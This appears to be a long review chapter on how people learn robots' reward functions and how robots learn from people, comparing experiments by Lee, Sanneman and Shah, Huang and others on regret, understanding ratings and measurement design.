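The full group's average improvement rating was 0.07 points below the open group's, and the published statistics imply that the true difference could be anywhere from about 0.34 points lower to 0.21 points higher. To show that two kinds of teaching produce practically the same ratings, researchers would have to decide in advance how large a difference to ignore, and then collect enough answers to rule out anything larger. If they had set that limit at a quarter of a point, these results would not have ruled out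 a larger difference.

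## An experiment that gave people the numbers: high understanding ratings and poor predictions

Demonstrations convey a reward function indirectly. The researchers know the function's weights and could just show them to people, which worked best in an experiment by Sanneman and Shah. Lee therefore ran a follow-up to test whether showing people the weights would also work better than his full feedback loop, and whether combining the two would work better still.

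Lee compared three groups of 68 adults. The numbers-only group read one page listing the domain's features and their weights, shown as a bar chart and as figures, then went straight to the ratings and prediction tests. The teaching-only group had the full feedback loop from the earlier experiment, with its demonstrations, practice tests, corrections and remedial lessons, but no numbers. The combined group had both the teaching and the numbers. He kept the numbers on every later page, including the test pages, so that nobody's score would depend on remembering them. The two robots, the questionnaires and the six final tests per robot were the same as before.

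Lee expected the combined group to predict best and the numbers-only group worst, with their understanding ratings in the same order.

| Measure | Domain | Numbers only | Teaching only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret (lower is better) | Average | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| | Delivery | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| | Skateboard | 1.07 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Understanding | Average | 4.21 | 3.65 | 4.19 |
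| | Delivery | 4.15 | 4.02 | 4.35 |
| | Skateboard | 4.28 | 3.29 | 4.03 |
| Perceived usability | Average | 3.76 | 3.25 | 3.22 |
| | Delivery | 3.82 | 3.69 | 3.57 |
| | Skateboard | 3.69 | 2.82 | 2.87 |
| Focused attention | Average | 4.16 | 4.22 | 4.46 |
| | Delivery | 4.17 | 4.27 | 4.52 |
| | Skateboard | 4.15 | 4.17 | 4.40 |

He was right that the numbers-only group would predict worst. Its regret was about three times that of either other group (p < .001 for both comparisons), while the combined and teaching-only groups did not differ reliably. The published statistics imply that the gap between the numbers-only and teaching-only groups was about one standard deviation, more than twice the gap between the open and full loops in the earlier experiment.

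People in the numbers-only group rated their understanding as highly as people in the combined group did, and both groups gave reliably higher ratings than the teaching-only group. The numbers-only group also found the learning less taxing, though the difference was reliable only in the skateboard domain.

The mismatch between understanding ratings and predictions is greatest in the skateboard domain. Over the six skateboard tests, the average person in the numbers-only group lost about six more points than the average person in the combined group, equivalent to ignoring the skateboard two or three times when the robot should have fetched it. Yet the numbers-only group rated its understanding of this robot slightly higher than that of the delivery robot (4.28 against 4.15). The difference is small and may be due to chance, but the other two groups' ratings were lower for the skateboard robot.

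### One group in two experiments

Lee writes that he randomly assigned people to the three groups, but the teaching-only group appears to be the same 68 people as the full-feedback group in the earlier experiment. When he compares the two experiments, he gives a single set of averages for the full loop, to three decimal places, and it fits the results of both. For example, its skateboard understanding rating of 3.294 produces both of the overall skateboard averages he reports, 3.34 for the earlier experiment and 3.87 for this one. The other measures match in the same way. Two separate groups of 68 people would almost never match so closely.

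If Lee did reuse the group, he couldn't have randomly assigned people between it and the two new groups, so the groups may have differed before the lessons began. He had also excluded two people from the full-feedback group, and he reports no such exclusions from the combined group.

The main result doesn't depend on the reused group, because Lee could have randomly assigned people to the numbers-only and combined groups. Their understanding ratings were almost identical, at 4.21 and 4.19, but regret was 0.66 in the numbers-only group and 0.22 in the combined group. Comparisons with the teaching-only group are less reliable. Because of the reuse, the full loop's regret of 0.24 comes from one set of people, so its appearance in a second experiment does not confirm it.

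### Knowing the points and planning the route

The numbers-only group's high ratings may have been a reasonable answer to a vague question. The questionnaire asked whether they understood "the game strategy", and someone who has just read a complete list of the points could fairly say yes. These people had the robot's exact objective in front of them while they drew their routes. By the standard of knowing the weights, they understood the robot better than the teaching-only group, who had to infer the weights from examples.

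They still had to turn the points into a route. In the Carnegie Mellon group's model, as Lee and colleagues describe it, a learner first approximates the weights from the demonstrations and then perhaps plans with them to work out what the robot will do. The numbers page gives people the weights but doesn't help them plan. Lee and colleagues had argued in 2022 that people may find it hard to work out the best behaviour from a list of numbers, especially if there are many features or the features are hard to define, such as aggressiveness in driving.

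The skateboard robot shows how much work the planning takes. Suppose the goal is *g* steps away and the skateboard is *d* steps away in the opposite direction. Walking to the goal loses *g* points. Fetching the skateboard and riding back loses

d + 0.175 × (d + g)

points, again ignoring any penalty for picking it up. Fetching is better whenever *d* is less than about 0.7 × *g*. If the skateboard is two steps away and the goal is three, the robot loses 2.875 points by fetching it and 3 by walking, so it should fetch it, but only just. A person who wants to get this right from the numbers has to think of both routes, count the steps on each and multiply by the right weights. If there is also a marked path nearby, they have a third route to consider.

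Someone who has watched the robot can skip most of this. After a few demonstrations they may notice that the robot fetches the skateboard when it is clearly closer than the goal. This rule of thumb will be right on most grids, and they can apply it without knowing that riding is worth 0.825. A demonstration shows the result of the robot's planning as well as evidence about its weights, which would explain how people with less information about the objective could predict the behaviour better.

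The combined group's results fit this account. Giving people the exact weights on top of the teaching lowered their regret only from 0.24 to 0.22, so imprecise knowledge of the weights may have accounted for little of the teaching-only group's error. With groups of this size, the effect of the numbers could have been anything from a reduction in regret of about 0.17 to an increase of about 0.12, and the reuse of the teaching-only group adds to the doubt. But the combined group had the weights on the screen, so a lack of information about them can't explain its remaining regret.

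### Misreading the numbers

People can misread the weights even when they are on the screen. In the skateboard domain, a participant who sees "+0.825" may think that riding earns points, although each step on the skateboard still loses 0.175. On a grid where the goal and the skateboard are each two steps away in opposite directions, this person would expect the robot to fetch the skateboard to gain points, when it should walk directly to the goal.

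One participant in the combined group wrote that moving with the orange rectangle "results in a + 0.825% energy change". The percentage sign is wrong, and the comment doesn't mention the penalty for each step. This is only one comment, and the participant may have understood the rule, but misreading it this way would be a mistake about the objective, even with the correct numbers on the page.

Lee's choice of weights may have made the mistake more likely. In his earlier studies, each skateboard step had a single negative weight, which replaced the ordinary step penalty. He changed this because people who learned from demonstrations had trouble inferring the signs of the weights. The old version might have been easier for people who only read the numbers, because they wouldn't have had to add two weights together.

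The routes people drew could help separate the possible causes. Someone who thinks riding earns points will send the robot to the skateboard too often, while someone who finds the sums tedious will probably draw the shortest route and ignore the skateboard even when it is worth fetching.

### What the numbers-only group missed

The numbers-only group also had a shorter lesson, a single page per robot instead of a series of demonstrations and tests. It began the final tests without having practised drawing that robot's routes or seen a correction, so some of its high regret may reflect inexperience with the task.

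The open-loop group from the earlier experiment, who only watched demonstrations, had a regret of 0.21 in the delivery domain and 0.62 in the skateboard domain. The numbers-only group had 0.25 and 1.07. Neither group had practised, so the large difference in the skateboard domain probably has more to do with the demonstrations than with practice. Lee did not test this difference, and he recruited the two groups for separate experiments, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

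A group that saw the numbers and took practice tests with corrections, but watched no demonstrations, would better separate the two explanations. Comparing the numbers-only group's regret on the first and last grids of the final tests would also help. The grids appeared in random order, so a sharp fall in regret would mean that unfamiliarity was part of the problem.

The experiment also lacked a group that knew only which features counted, so we can't tell how much the numbers improved people's predictions. The numbers-only group had much higher regret than people who had been through the teaching, but it may have done better than people who guessed that the robot would take the shortest route.

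### Did the ratings come too early?

People in the numbers-only group rated their understanding before trying to predict any of that robot's actions. Lee notes that their opinions might have changed if he had asked after the tests. Some of them seem to have noticed a gap in their understanding by the end of the study. When Lee asked for general comments, one person suggested "an example puzzle with optimal moves demonstrated", and another said that a demonstration might have helped more than written rules.

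Early rating can't be the whole explanation, though. The open-loop group also rated its understanding without a practice test, but its rating for the skateboard robot was 3.59, compared with 4.28 from the numbers-only group. The combined group had practised and seen its mistakes corrected, yet it still gave higher ratings than the teaching-only group, even though the two groups had nearly the same regret. In both comparisons, people who had the numbers felt they understood more, whether or not they could predict better.

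Practice does seem to have affected how people compared the two robots. Each numbers page listed three features and three weights, so the skateboard robot probably looked no more complicated than the delivery robot. People had to plan a few routes to find out that it was more complicated. The combined group had done so, and rated its understanding of the skateboard robot 0.32 points lower than that of the delivery robot. The teaching-only group rated its understanding of the skateboard robot 0.72 points lower.

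Every participant had taken six tests on the first robot before rating the second, so researchers could check whether people in the numbers-only group gave more cautious ratings the second time. If they did, they had learned something about the limits of the numbers from predicting the first robot. Otherwise, they may have needed someone to point out their mistakes.

Lee worries that people who overestimate their understanding may stop learning too early, and he argues that teaching software should test people instead of relying on their own judgement. The worry seems plausible, particularly since the numbers-only group also found the learning easy, but this experiment couldn't test it because nobody could choose when to stop. To test it, researchers would have to offer people demonstrations after the numbers page and record how many declined them.

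### Demonstrations for people who already know the weights

In the model of an ideal learner, a demonstration is informative if it rules out some possible weights. The combined group already knew the weights, so under that model they should have gained nothing from the demonstrations. Yet they rated the improvement from each demonstration or test at 3.77 on average, compared with 3.23 for the teaching-only group (p = .001), and their ratings were higher for both robots.

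Perhaps the demonstrations taught the combined group how the numbers turn into routes, which an ideal learner could work out alone. The group's predictions had a third of the numbers-only group's regret, which supports this explanation. However, part of the higher rating may reflect the pleasure of having one's expectations confirmed. One participant in the combined group said they would have chosen the demonstrated route anyway, because they knew that yellow squares were bad. Another said that a demonstration had reinforced the importance of getting the orange rectangle. A person could rate either experience as an improvement, even though the first taught them nothing new about the route.

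The combined group also reported paying more attention than the other two groups, with a score of 4.46 compared with 4.22 and 4.16. People may find demonstrations more interesting when they can check them against a rule. But having the weights did not make the skateboard lesson feel much easier. The combined group rated the lesson's usability at 2.87, compared with 2.82 for the teaching-only group. If inferring the weights had been the tiring part, being given them should have made more difference. The strain seems more likely to have come from planning routes and getting them wrong.

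The skateboard results suggest that people struggle to apply the numbers, but the numbers-only group did not report feeling overwhelmed. Its usability score of 3.69 was the highest that any group in either experiment gave the skateboard robot. These results only partly support a common objection to numerical explanations, which *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* raises when it describes direct communication of rewards as overwhelming and unintuitive in complex environments. Feeling overwhelmed gives people a reason to ask for help, and without it these participants may not have known that they needed any.

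Lee suggests that numbers alone become less adequate as a domain gets more complex. The results from his two domains are consistent with this, but the domains differ in several ways, including grid size and the amount of planning, so the experiment can't show which kind of complexity matters.

### Too many numbers: the apartment experiments

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues asked people to guess what price a statistical model would predict for apartments in New York City. The task involved no route planning, but the model worked much like the robot's reward function. It multiplied each feature of an apartment, such as its floor area or number of bathrooms, by a fixed weight and added up the results.

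In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 1,250 people to five groups. Two groups saw the formula of a model that predicted apartment prices, with two features for one group and eight for the other. Two more groups learned whether the model used two or eight features but did not see the formula. The last group had no model. Everyone saw the same apartments with all eight features listed. The two models predicted the same rounded prices for the apartments used to compare the groups' guesses. People with a model first saw its predictions for ten apartments, along with the real prices, and then guessed its predictions for new ones. The researchers scored each guess by its simulation error, the distance between the guess and the model's prediction.

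People who saw the two-feature formula made the smallest errors, as the researchers had expected. People who saw the eight-feature formula had everything they needed to calculate the answer, but they made the largest errors, larger even than those of people who had seen only examples of the model's predictions. The researchers had not planned this comparison, but the same pattern appeared in a second experiment with 750 new participants and prices a tenth as high.

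Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the long formula gave people too much information at once. Their best evidence for overload comes from a different task, in which people had to notice that the model was wrong. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it priced a one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. The difference almost disappeared in a later experiment that added a message pointing out the unusual apartments. This suggests that the formula had distracted people from the apartment itself, but it doesn't show directly that overload also made their guesses about the model worse.

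Lee compares the eight-feature result with his own and describes it as arguably a case of high understanding and poor prediction. The comparison works well for prediction, and the apartment study is stronger in one respect. All of its groups with a model had seen ten examples, so a lack of examples can't explain why the people with the long formula did badly. The comparison is weaker for understanding. In these two experiments, the researchers asked people how confident they were in their guesses and in the model's prices, not how well they felt they understood the model. So it is unclear whether people with the long formula had the inflated sense of understanding that Lee's numbers-only group may have had.

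In the first apartment experiment, people with the two-feature formula said they were more confident that the model was right than people with the hidden eight-feature model did, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. But their own estimates of the real prices were no closer to the model's predictions. The difference in confidence did not appear reliably in the second experiment.

The two studies suggest that weights help people predict what a machine will do if they can do the calculation. Weights for two features improved the predictions of people who also had examples, but weights for eight features made them worse. In Lee's study, weights for three features made little difference to people who also had demonstrations, and people who had only the weights predicted poorly when they had to compare whole routes. The tasks differ too much for these results to show how the number of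 features affects prediction. Researchers could test the idea more directly by giving people the weights for a robot with one feature besides steps, then adding features one at a time.

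## Asking people to state or recognise the objective

Lee's numbers-only group had the robot's weights on the screen and still drew poor routes. Conversely, a person might draw good routes without being able to say what earns or loses the robot points. Researchers can't detect this from regret alone, so some also ask about the objective directly. They can ask people to state it, by naming the features and saying how much each one matters. They can also ask people to recognise the robot's behaviour, by picking its route from several the researchers drew. Recognising a route should be easier than predicting one, because people don't have to think of the route themselves.

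### Sanneman and Shah's four questions

In 2021, Sanneman and Shah proposed four measures, two about the reward function and two about the behaviour that follows from it.

| Measure | What the person does | How researchers score it |
|---|---|---|
| Free response | Describes how the robot seems to make decisions | Overlap with the true features and their true ranking |
| Feature selection | Picks the relevant features from a list and weights them | Overlap with the true features and their true ranking |
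| Choice among routes | Picks the route that the robot would prefer | Share of correct choices |
| Best demonstration | Produces the best route they can | One minus normalised regret |

The overlap between two lists is

overlap = items in both lists / items in at least one list

Suppose a participant in the delivery domain says that mud matters most to the robot, then steps, then how close it gets to a wall. The true features are recharging, mud and steps. Two features are in both lists and four are in at least one, so the overlap is 2/4, or 0.5.

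To compare the rankings, a researcher breaks each one into pairs. Ranking by the size of the weights gives recharging over mud, recharging over steps, and mud over steps. The participant ranked mud over steps, mud over walls, and steps over walls. Of the five distinct pairs, only mud over steps is in both lists, so the overlap is 0.2.

People can't raise their score by naming everything they can think of. If this participant had not mentioned walls, the overlap would have been 2/3 for the features and 1/3 for the ranking. But someone who thinks it too obvious to mention that robots prefer short routes will also lose marks in the free response for leaving out steps, though they would probably tick "steps" on a list. A list, however, may draw people's attention to features they had never noticed, so the two measures complement each other.

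### What a ranking leaves out

In Lee's experiments, participants already know which features count, so only their rankings of those features could show a difference between them. With three features, a person who puts one pair in the wrong order scores 0.5, because their ranking and the correct one share two of the four distinct ordered pairs they contain between them. Someone who ranks the features at random scores 0.4 on average, so a single score of 0.5 is weak evidence that a person has learned anything.

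The ranking also leaves out the signs of the weights. *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Sanneman, Tucker and Shah, 2023) later used the ranking to measure whether people know the features, and defined it by the magnitudes of the weights. A person who believes that the robot gains 3 points for mud and loses 3.5 for recharging would get a perfect score.

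Even among people who get the signs right, someone who ranks the features better can make worse predictions. Suppose two people both know that a recharge is worth 3.5 steps. One thinks a mud patch is as bad as 1.5 steps. They rank the features perfectly but get Ana's grid wrong, because they don't expect the robot to take two extra steps to avoid the mud. The other thinks a patch is as bad as 3.8 steps. They wrongly rank mud above recharging and score only 0.5, but they predict the best route on both Ana's grid and Ben's.

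### What equal weighting assumes

Sanneman and Shah combine the four scores into a composite for features (F), a composite for policy (P) and an overall composite (C), giving the parts equal weight. Written as averages, these are

F = (free response + feature selection) / 2
P = (choice among routes + best demonstration) / 2
C = (F + P) / 2

Equal weights are a reasonable default when nobody knows which measure is best, and they stop researchers from choosing weights that favour their own teaching method. However, they imply that a gain of 0.1 counts the same on every measure, which is doubtful because guessing produces different scores on different measures. A person who guesses among four routes will be right a quarter of the time, while a person who draws the shortest route on Ben's grid gets full marks for the best demonstration.

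The overall composite, C, can also hide the difference researchers most want to see. Someone who has memorised the weights but plans badly might score 0.9 on F and 0.4 on P. Someone who has watched the robot for a long time but never thought about points might score the reverse. Both would get 0.65 on C, although the first would be better at correcting the robot's reward function and the second would be a calmer passenger.

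Some evidence suggests that the two composites measure different things. *Transparent Value Alignment* (Sanneman, 2023) describes an experiment that tested the four measures on people. Sanneman and Shah also published the experiment as *Validating Metrics for Reward Alignment in Human-Autonomy Teaming*. A factor analysis, which looks for measures on which the same people tend to do well, produced two components, feature alignment (how closely a person's features and weights match the robot's) and policy alignment (how closely the resulting behaviour matches). The measures agreed better within each pair than across pairs, which is a good reason to report F and P separately.

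According to Sanneman and colleagues, the two behaviour measures had weaker factor loadings, meaning they were less closely tied to the component they were supposed to reflect. If so, a composite with equal weights gives these noisier measures as much influence as the others. Researchers could give them less weight, but the total would then depend mostly on whether people can state the objective, which may not be what the researchers care about.

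### How the choice of measures can favour an explanation

Sanneman and Shah compared a broad range of explanations in *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022). People understood less and reported a higher workload when the reward function had more features. Telling people the reward function directly worked well however many features there were. Abstractions, which group related features together, were the next best method, and they also lowered the workload when the reward function was complex.

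This seems to contradict Lee's experiment, where people who received only the numbers made the worst predictions. One reason may be that the two experiments compared the numbers with different kinds of teaching. According to Lee, the demonstrations in Sanneman and Shah's experiment came from a method called Highlights, which shows the robot in situations where its best and worst actions differ most in value. Highlights has no practice tests or corrections.

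Another reason may be that Sanneman and Shah used a suite of assessments, while Lee scored only the routes people drew. If part of a person's score depends on naming and ranking the features, people who have just read the weights can get that part right by repeating what they read, while people who have watched demonstrations have to work it out. Researchers who compare weights with demonstrations should therefore report the behaviour measures separately from the questions about features.

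### When ranking and drawing disagree

Sanneman and colleagues compared a feature measure with a behaviour measure in two online experiments. They recruited 51 people for one and 47 for the other, and analysed answers from 45 people in each. Participants saw a simplified picture of a reward function, ranked its features by importance and drew the best path they could.

In the first experiment, each square of a 25-square grid was worth between −1 and 1 point. The simplified picture was a heat map that merged the squares into between one and eight regions. Some maps merged squares with similar rewards and were quite accurate. Others merged whole rows or columns regardless of reward. The researchers measured each map's distortion, or inaccuracy, as the average squared error a person would make by using the best single estimate for each region. For example, if a region contains two squares worth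 0.2 and 0.6, the best estimate is 0.4, which is off by 0.2 for each square, so the distortion is 0.04.

In the second experiment, participants planned a path through coloured samples whose value depended on how blue they were. This time the heat map covered a separate colour chart, so participants had to apply the information to the grid themselves.

If both measures reflect understanding, both should fall as distortion rises. The correlations were as follows.

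| Reward function | Ranking and distortion | Best demonstration and distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, random rewards | −0.83 | −0.68 |
| Grid, rewards falling with distance from one square | −0.97 | −0.63 |
| Colours, rewards changing smoothly | −0.47 | Weak, not significant |
| Colours, rewards changing in jumps | −0.40 | Weak, not significant |

The ranking followed the quality of the explanation in all four cases, while the drawn paths did so only on the grid. Sanneman and colleagues give two reasons for the colour result. Some participants guessed the best path even when their heat map contained no useful information. Participants also had to translate the heat map into a plan for a different grid, which made even an accurate map harder to use.

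The ranking is not necessarily the better measure of understanding. A person can almost read it off the heat map, so a strong correlation with the map's accuracy may show mainly that people can read maps. The drawn path is a noisier measure partly because it requires planning, but people also have to plan when they anticipate what a real robot will do. The problem with guessing is easier to fix, because researchers could leave out grids where the best path is also the most obvious one.

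For these experiments, the researchers also changed the formula for the best demonstration. They now divided the regret by the gap between the best and the worst possible path:

score = 1 − (R(best) − R(participant)) / (R(best) − R(worst))

This avoids the 2021 formula's problem with negative rewards, because the gap is always positive and the score lies between zero and one. But somebody has to decide how low a route's reward can go. On Ana's grid, the best route earns −8 points and hers earns −9. If the worst route within the time limit earns −18, she scores 0.9. If a longer time limit allows a route worth −28, she scores 0.95 for the same drawing.

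### Picking the car's route out of four

Huang and colleagues used a recognition test in their driving study, first published in 2017 and then in a journal in 2019. The car's reward function had five features: closeness to another car, acceleration, departures from its initial speed, turning and distance from the goal. The weight on closeness was −64, multiplying a bell-shaped function of the two cars' positions. The researchers did not think they could ask people to write down such numbers. They also decided against asking people to drive as the car would, because people find it easier to drive like themselves than like someone else.

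Participants watched examples of the car's driving and then saw six new traffic situations. For each situation, they chose which of four trajectories best matched the car's style and rated each trajectory's match from 1 to 7. The researchers recruited 191 people for the main study and kept 161, excluding those who could not say afterwards what the car's two possible goals had been.

The wrong options matter as much in a recognition test as the choice of grids does in a prediction test. Huang and colleagues chose wrong trajectories that were clearly worse under the car's true objective, so participants didn't have to distinguish between nearly equal options. They also included two trajectories for each strategy, such as merging in front of another car or behind it. A person who knew only that the car would merge behind could rule out two options but would have to guess between the other two,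 and would be right about half the time. Someone guessing at random would get an average of 1.5 of the six questions right and have a 17% chance of getting at least three, so six questions are enough to compare groups but not to judge one person.

The person's confidence rating was added to their score for a correct answer and subtracted for a wrong one. A wrong answer given with a confidence of 6 scored −6, while one given with a confidence of 2 scored −2. *Optimizing for Robot Transparency* (Huang, 2019) illustrates the danger of confident mistakes with a safety driver who fails to take control of an autonomous car because they wrongly expect it to handle a dangerous situation.

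However, the combined score makes it hard to separate what a person knows from how confidently they answer. Suppose two people each get four of the six right. If one always gives a confidence of 6 and the other always gives 3, their average scores are 2 and 1. The first seems to have learned twice as much, though both recognised the same number of trajectories. Anyone who is right more than half the time can also raise their expected score by always giving a confidence of 7, however unsure they feel. Reporting accuracy and confidence separately would avoid both problems.

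Participants' mistakes suggest that many were not weighing up the features. The number of examples they saw made almost no difference (r = 0.03), but the kind of example mattered a great deal. People tended to do well on a strategy they had seen. If they had seen only the opposite strategy, they did worse than people who had seen neither. For example, people who had only watched the car merge behind others tended to think it always would. In a follow-up, the researchers added examples so that people saw every strategy. People shown examples chosen using the best of the researchers' models of an inexact learner then scored higher than people who had watched random driving, but the difference was only just significant (p = .049).

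A recognition test could collect more information if people ranked all the routes instead of choosing one. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, judge a reward function by how closely its ranking of trajectories matches a person's. Researchers could reverse this and judge the person by how closely their ranking matches the robot's. Suppose three routes on a delivery grid earn −8, −9 and −12. Someone who picks the −8 route as the best but ranks the −12 route above the −9 route has misunderstood something that a single choice would not reveal.

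### Half of the participants got the signs right

In his experiment on feedback, Lee ended each domain with an exploratory measure. After the teaching and the six prediction tests, participants gave their best guess at the weight of each feature. Lee checked only the sign of each guess, that is, whether the participant thought the feature earned or lost the robot points.

| Domain | Open loop | Partial loop | Full loop |
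|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 34 of 66 (52%) | 37 of 68 (54%) | 40 of 68 (59%) |
| Skateboard | 36 of 66 (55%) | 34 of 66 (52%) | 37 of 68 (54%) |

The totals vary because six of the 408 answers are missing due to technical problems. Lee counts each participant once per domain, so "correct" presumably means that the participant got all three signs right.

In that case, half is much better than chance. If people flipped a coin for each feature, about one in eight would get all three signs right, or 8 or 9 people in a group of 68. If they already assumed that steps lose points and guessed only the other two signs, about one in four would, or 17 people. If mistakes on the three features were independent, a success rate of 55% would mean people got about 82% of the individual signs right.

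The result is still poor for people who had just watched demonstrations about exactly these features. It surprised Lee, who takes it as a further sign that people don't work out the weights the way inverse reinforcement learning does. In the delivery domain, the share of correct answers rose and regret fell as people got more feedback. The share of correct answers did not rise with feedback in the skateboard domain, where Lee suggests people may have relied more on imitation because the domain was harder. But groups of this size would need to differ by about 17 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation, and the largest gap is only 7, so the figures can't show whether feedback helped people learn the signs in either domain.

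Some of the wrong signs may not reflect wrong beliefs. A person who thinks of mud as "a penalty of 3" might enter 3 instead of −3. The skateboard domain has a more serious problem, because the correct sign depends on how the researchers wrote the reward function. Lee gave riding and the marked path positive weights, which partly offset the step penalty. But a participant might reasonably think that the robot loses 1 point for a step on foot, 0.175 for a step on the skateboard and 0.5125 for a step along the marked path. These numbers lead to the same routes as Lee's, provided the robot doesn't ride along the marked path, but all three are negative, so two of the signs would fail Lee's check.

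This excuse doesn't work in the delivery domain, where entering a mud patch loses points and a recharge earns them whether or not a person includes the step itself.

### Can people predict well without stating the weights?

In the delivery domain, 28 of the 68 people in the full-feedback group got at least one sign wrong, yet the group's average regret was only 0.16, or about three-quarters of a step per test. These figures alone don't show that people can predict the robot well without knowing whether a feature is good or bad, because the average also includes the other 40 people.

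The group results don't prove this, because the people who got the signs wrong may also have drawn the bad routes. Even if these 28 people had all the regret and the other 40 drew perfect routes, the 28 would average 0.39 per test, less than the regret of one needless mud crossing on each grid (0.64). That is a fairly small error for people who had a feature backwards, if their answers reflect what they believed. It is possible, though, because a grid without a charging station doesn't test beliefs about recharging. Comparing the regret of people with correct and incorrect signs would help show whether the wrong signs went with worse routes, but Lee's tables don't include that comparison.

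If the people who got the signs wrong predict nearly as well as the others, they may have the rough, unspoken sense of the trade-offs that Huang and colleagues consider sufficient. Or they may have learned a habit that happens to work on most of the test grids, like the people who expected the car always to merge behind. Pairs of grids like Ana's and Ben's, which expose habits, would help to distinguish these two explanations. A person who gets several such pairs right but can't state the weights probably understands the trade-off but has trouble putting it into numbers.

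Researchers could also ask about the trade-off in steps, which is how people think about routes. For example, they could ask, "How many extra steps would the robot take to avoid one mud patch?" People can't mix up the sign of the answer, and it doesn't depend on how the weights are scaled. Two or three would be right, while zero or ten would reveal the kind of mistake that Ana or Ben made. In the skateboard domain, researchers could ask how far the robot would go to fetch the skateboard if the goal is ten steps away in the opposite direction. The answer is about seven steps, and a person could get close to it after watching enough demonstrations, without thinking of riding as worth 0.825 points.

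## When the person teaches the robot: judging what it has learned

In the experiments so far, the robot had the right objective and the person had to work it out. In many homes it would be the other way round. A person who wants a robot to put away the dishes knows how to stack them, and has to teach this to the robot by demonstrating the task or answering its questions. To choose good examples and know when to stop, they need some idea of what the robot has learned.

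Suppose another participant, Carla, is teaching the delivery robot that a mud patch is as bad as three steps. After a few demonstrations, the robot estimates that it is only as bad as one. On Ana's grid, where a detour of two extra steps avoids the mud, Carla wants the robot to take the detour, but it will drive straight through. Researchers can measure how much reward this mistake loses or whether Carla predicts it, and most concentrate on the lost reward.

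### Regret with the roles reversed

The two kinds of regret look almost the same on paper.

| | Person learns from the robot | Robot learns from the person |
|---|---|---|
| Whose objective sets the score | The robot's | The person's |
| Whose route gets the score | The one the person predicts | The one the robot would take |
| Regret | R_robot(best route) − R_robot(person's predicted route) | R_person(best route) − R_person(robot's route) |
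| Zero regret means | The person predicted a route as good as the best one | The robot does as well as the person could want |

A robot that is still learning usually keeps many possible sets of weights, each with a probability, so researchers average its regret over them. If Carla's robot assigned 70% probability to weights that send it through the mud and 30% to weights that send it around the mud, its average regret on Ana's grid would be 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 steps.

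The robot's regret is the same whether Carla knows exactly what the robot has missed or thinks the lesson is finished. Low regret is still indirect evidence that a teacher knows what the robot is missing, because someone who knows this can choose better examples. But a robot can also learn well from a person who has no idea of its progress, if the examples happen to be good.

### Comparing the teacher's estimate with the robot's accuracy

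In *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019) measured both the robot's performance and people's beliefs about it. They asked 87 people online to teach a virtual character to sort objects into three bins. Objects in an inner ring belonged in the nearest bin, and objects in an outer ring belonged in the bin of the same shape. Participants taught the task twice. The second time, before each example showed the right answer, the character gave feedback by moving to the bin it expected.

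Afterwards, participants rated how far they agreed that the character had learned each rule. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and calculated

discrepancy = person's rating − robot's accuracy

where accuracy is the average probability that the character gives to the correct bin. A positive result means that the person overestimates the character. The two scales don't match perfectly. A character that guesses evenly among three bins has an accuracy of 0.33, so a person who correctly says that it has learned nothing appears to underestimate it by 0.33. The measure is therefore better for comparing two ways of teaching than for judging one person.

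The effect of feedback depended on what the character started with.

| Character's starting point | Its accuracy, with feedback | Discrepancy, with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| No preference between rules | No significant change | Smaller for both rules |
| Strong bias towards the nearest bin | Higher | No significant change |
| Unable to detect shape | Lower | Smaller for the shape rule |

In the last case, the character could never learn the shape rule. Participants who saw its wrong guesses gave it more examples, apparently until they realised that it couldn't learn. Their character ended up less accurate, but they were better at judging what it had learned. A researcher who looked only at the character's performance would have concluded that the feedback did harm. In the second case, the character learned more, but participants' estimates of what it had learned did not become significantly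 more accurate.

### What people made of the robot's gaze

Huang and colleagues then repeated the task with 17 students and a PR2, a research robot with two arms and a movable head. When a student picked up an object, the robot turned its head towards the bin where it expected the object to go. It turned faster when it was more confident, though hardly anyone noticed. The researchers did not explain the gaze, because they wanted to know whether people would understand it on their own. The robot started with the bias towards the nearest bin.

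Nine students realised that the gaze was related to what the robot had learned. With the gaze, they judged the robot's grasp of the nearest-bin rule more accurately, and it learned more from them. The other eight thought that the robot was looking at where the object had come from, or acknowledging the example (looking down at the bin in front resembled a nod). With the gaze, their judgements were not significantly more accurate and their robot did not learn significantly more. These eight still said that the gaze made it easier to tell what the robot knew (p = .049) and when to stop teaching (p = .036).

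The two results are a reason to be cautious about ratings, but they are not firm proof. They come from eight people and seven questions, and the session with gaze always came second, so the task may have felt easier because people had done it before. Eight people are also too few to rule out a small improvement in their estimates.

Other experiments suggest that a robot can look as if it is learning when it isn't. Dallas, Dallas and Louie (2026), in *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics*, reviewed 20 papers on people teaching robots. In some of the experiments, people exaggerated their movements or changed their timing in response to a robot's gaze or scripted reactions, even though its software never updated. Dallas and colleagues suggest diagnosing problems in the teaching by comparing what a robot has learned with what its teacher believes it has learned.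 In their review, however, they inferred the teachers' beliefs from what each robot displayed, so they can't say how much the two differed.

### Questions that hide what the robot has learned

Some robots learn by showing a person two ways of doing a task and asking which is better. Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021), in *Here's What I've Learned*, point out that people also draw conclusions from the questions. Suppose a robot knows where to stack the dishes but not how high to carry them. The most informative question for the robot might compare a low path that stacks the dishes with a high path that doesn't. The robot learns from the answer how high to carry the dishes, but the person may conclude that the robot still doesn't know where to stack them.

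A more revealing question would show two paths that both stack the dishes and differ only in height. Sometimes the answer to such a question teaches the robot very little, for instance if both paths have the same average height. The researchers therefore chose questions by a combined score:

score = information the robot expects to gain + λ × how strongly the question should lead the person to the right conclusion

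A larger λ gives more weight to keeping the person informed.

In simulations, the robot's regret fell about as fast with these combined questions as with purely informative ones. The combined questions also gave the simulated people a better idea of what the robot had learned, but the setup largely guaranteed this result, because the researchers used the same model of human reasoning to simulate the people and to choose the questions.

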